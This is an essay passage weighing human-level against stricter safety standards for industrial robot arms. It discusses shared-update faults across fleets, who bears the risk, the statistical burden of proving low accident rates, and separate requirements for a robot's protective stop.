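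A human-level standard can account for this because the yearly average includes the bad update, but that average is hard to know beforehand. A fleet might run for years without a bad update, and its record would then make it look safer than it is. This is a good reason to require a margin of safety, and an even better one to require that engineers can detect a shared fault and stop the whole fleet quickly. But a repair can also reach every robot in a day, while a thousand workers can't all improve their habits that fast.

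Another argument for strictness is that the people who program a robot arm usually don't share the risk. A worker who handles heavy parts carelessly may crush her own foot, so she has a reason to be careful. The engineers who program the arm are usually somewhere else. Fines and compensation can give their company a reason to be careful too, but only if accidents are discovered and the person holding the emergency button doesn't take all the blame. The arm may also put new people at risk. If it halves the number of accidents but most of the remaining victims are cleaners who were never at risk before, the cleaners can reasonably object that the lower average doesn't help them.

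A human-level standard becomes stricter in practice once a regulator asks for proof. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes fewer than 5 accidents per million tasks, a company would need 600,000 tasks without an accident. A robot with a true rate of 2 per million would have only about a 30% chance of doing this. Otherwise, its maker would need a longer trial or a safer robot.

The two standards also suit different aspects of the arm's performance. Its overall injury rate can sensibly be compared with that of people doing the same work, but its protective stop, which other workers rely on whenever they step into its path, has no human equivalent. An employer could reasonably require the arm to injure fewer people than human workers did and also hold the stop to the far stricter industrial limit. If the arm met the human standard but its stop failed too often, the employer should keep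 people out of its reach until the stop was repaired.
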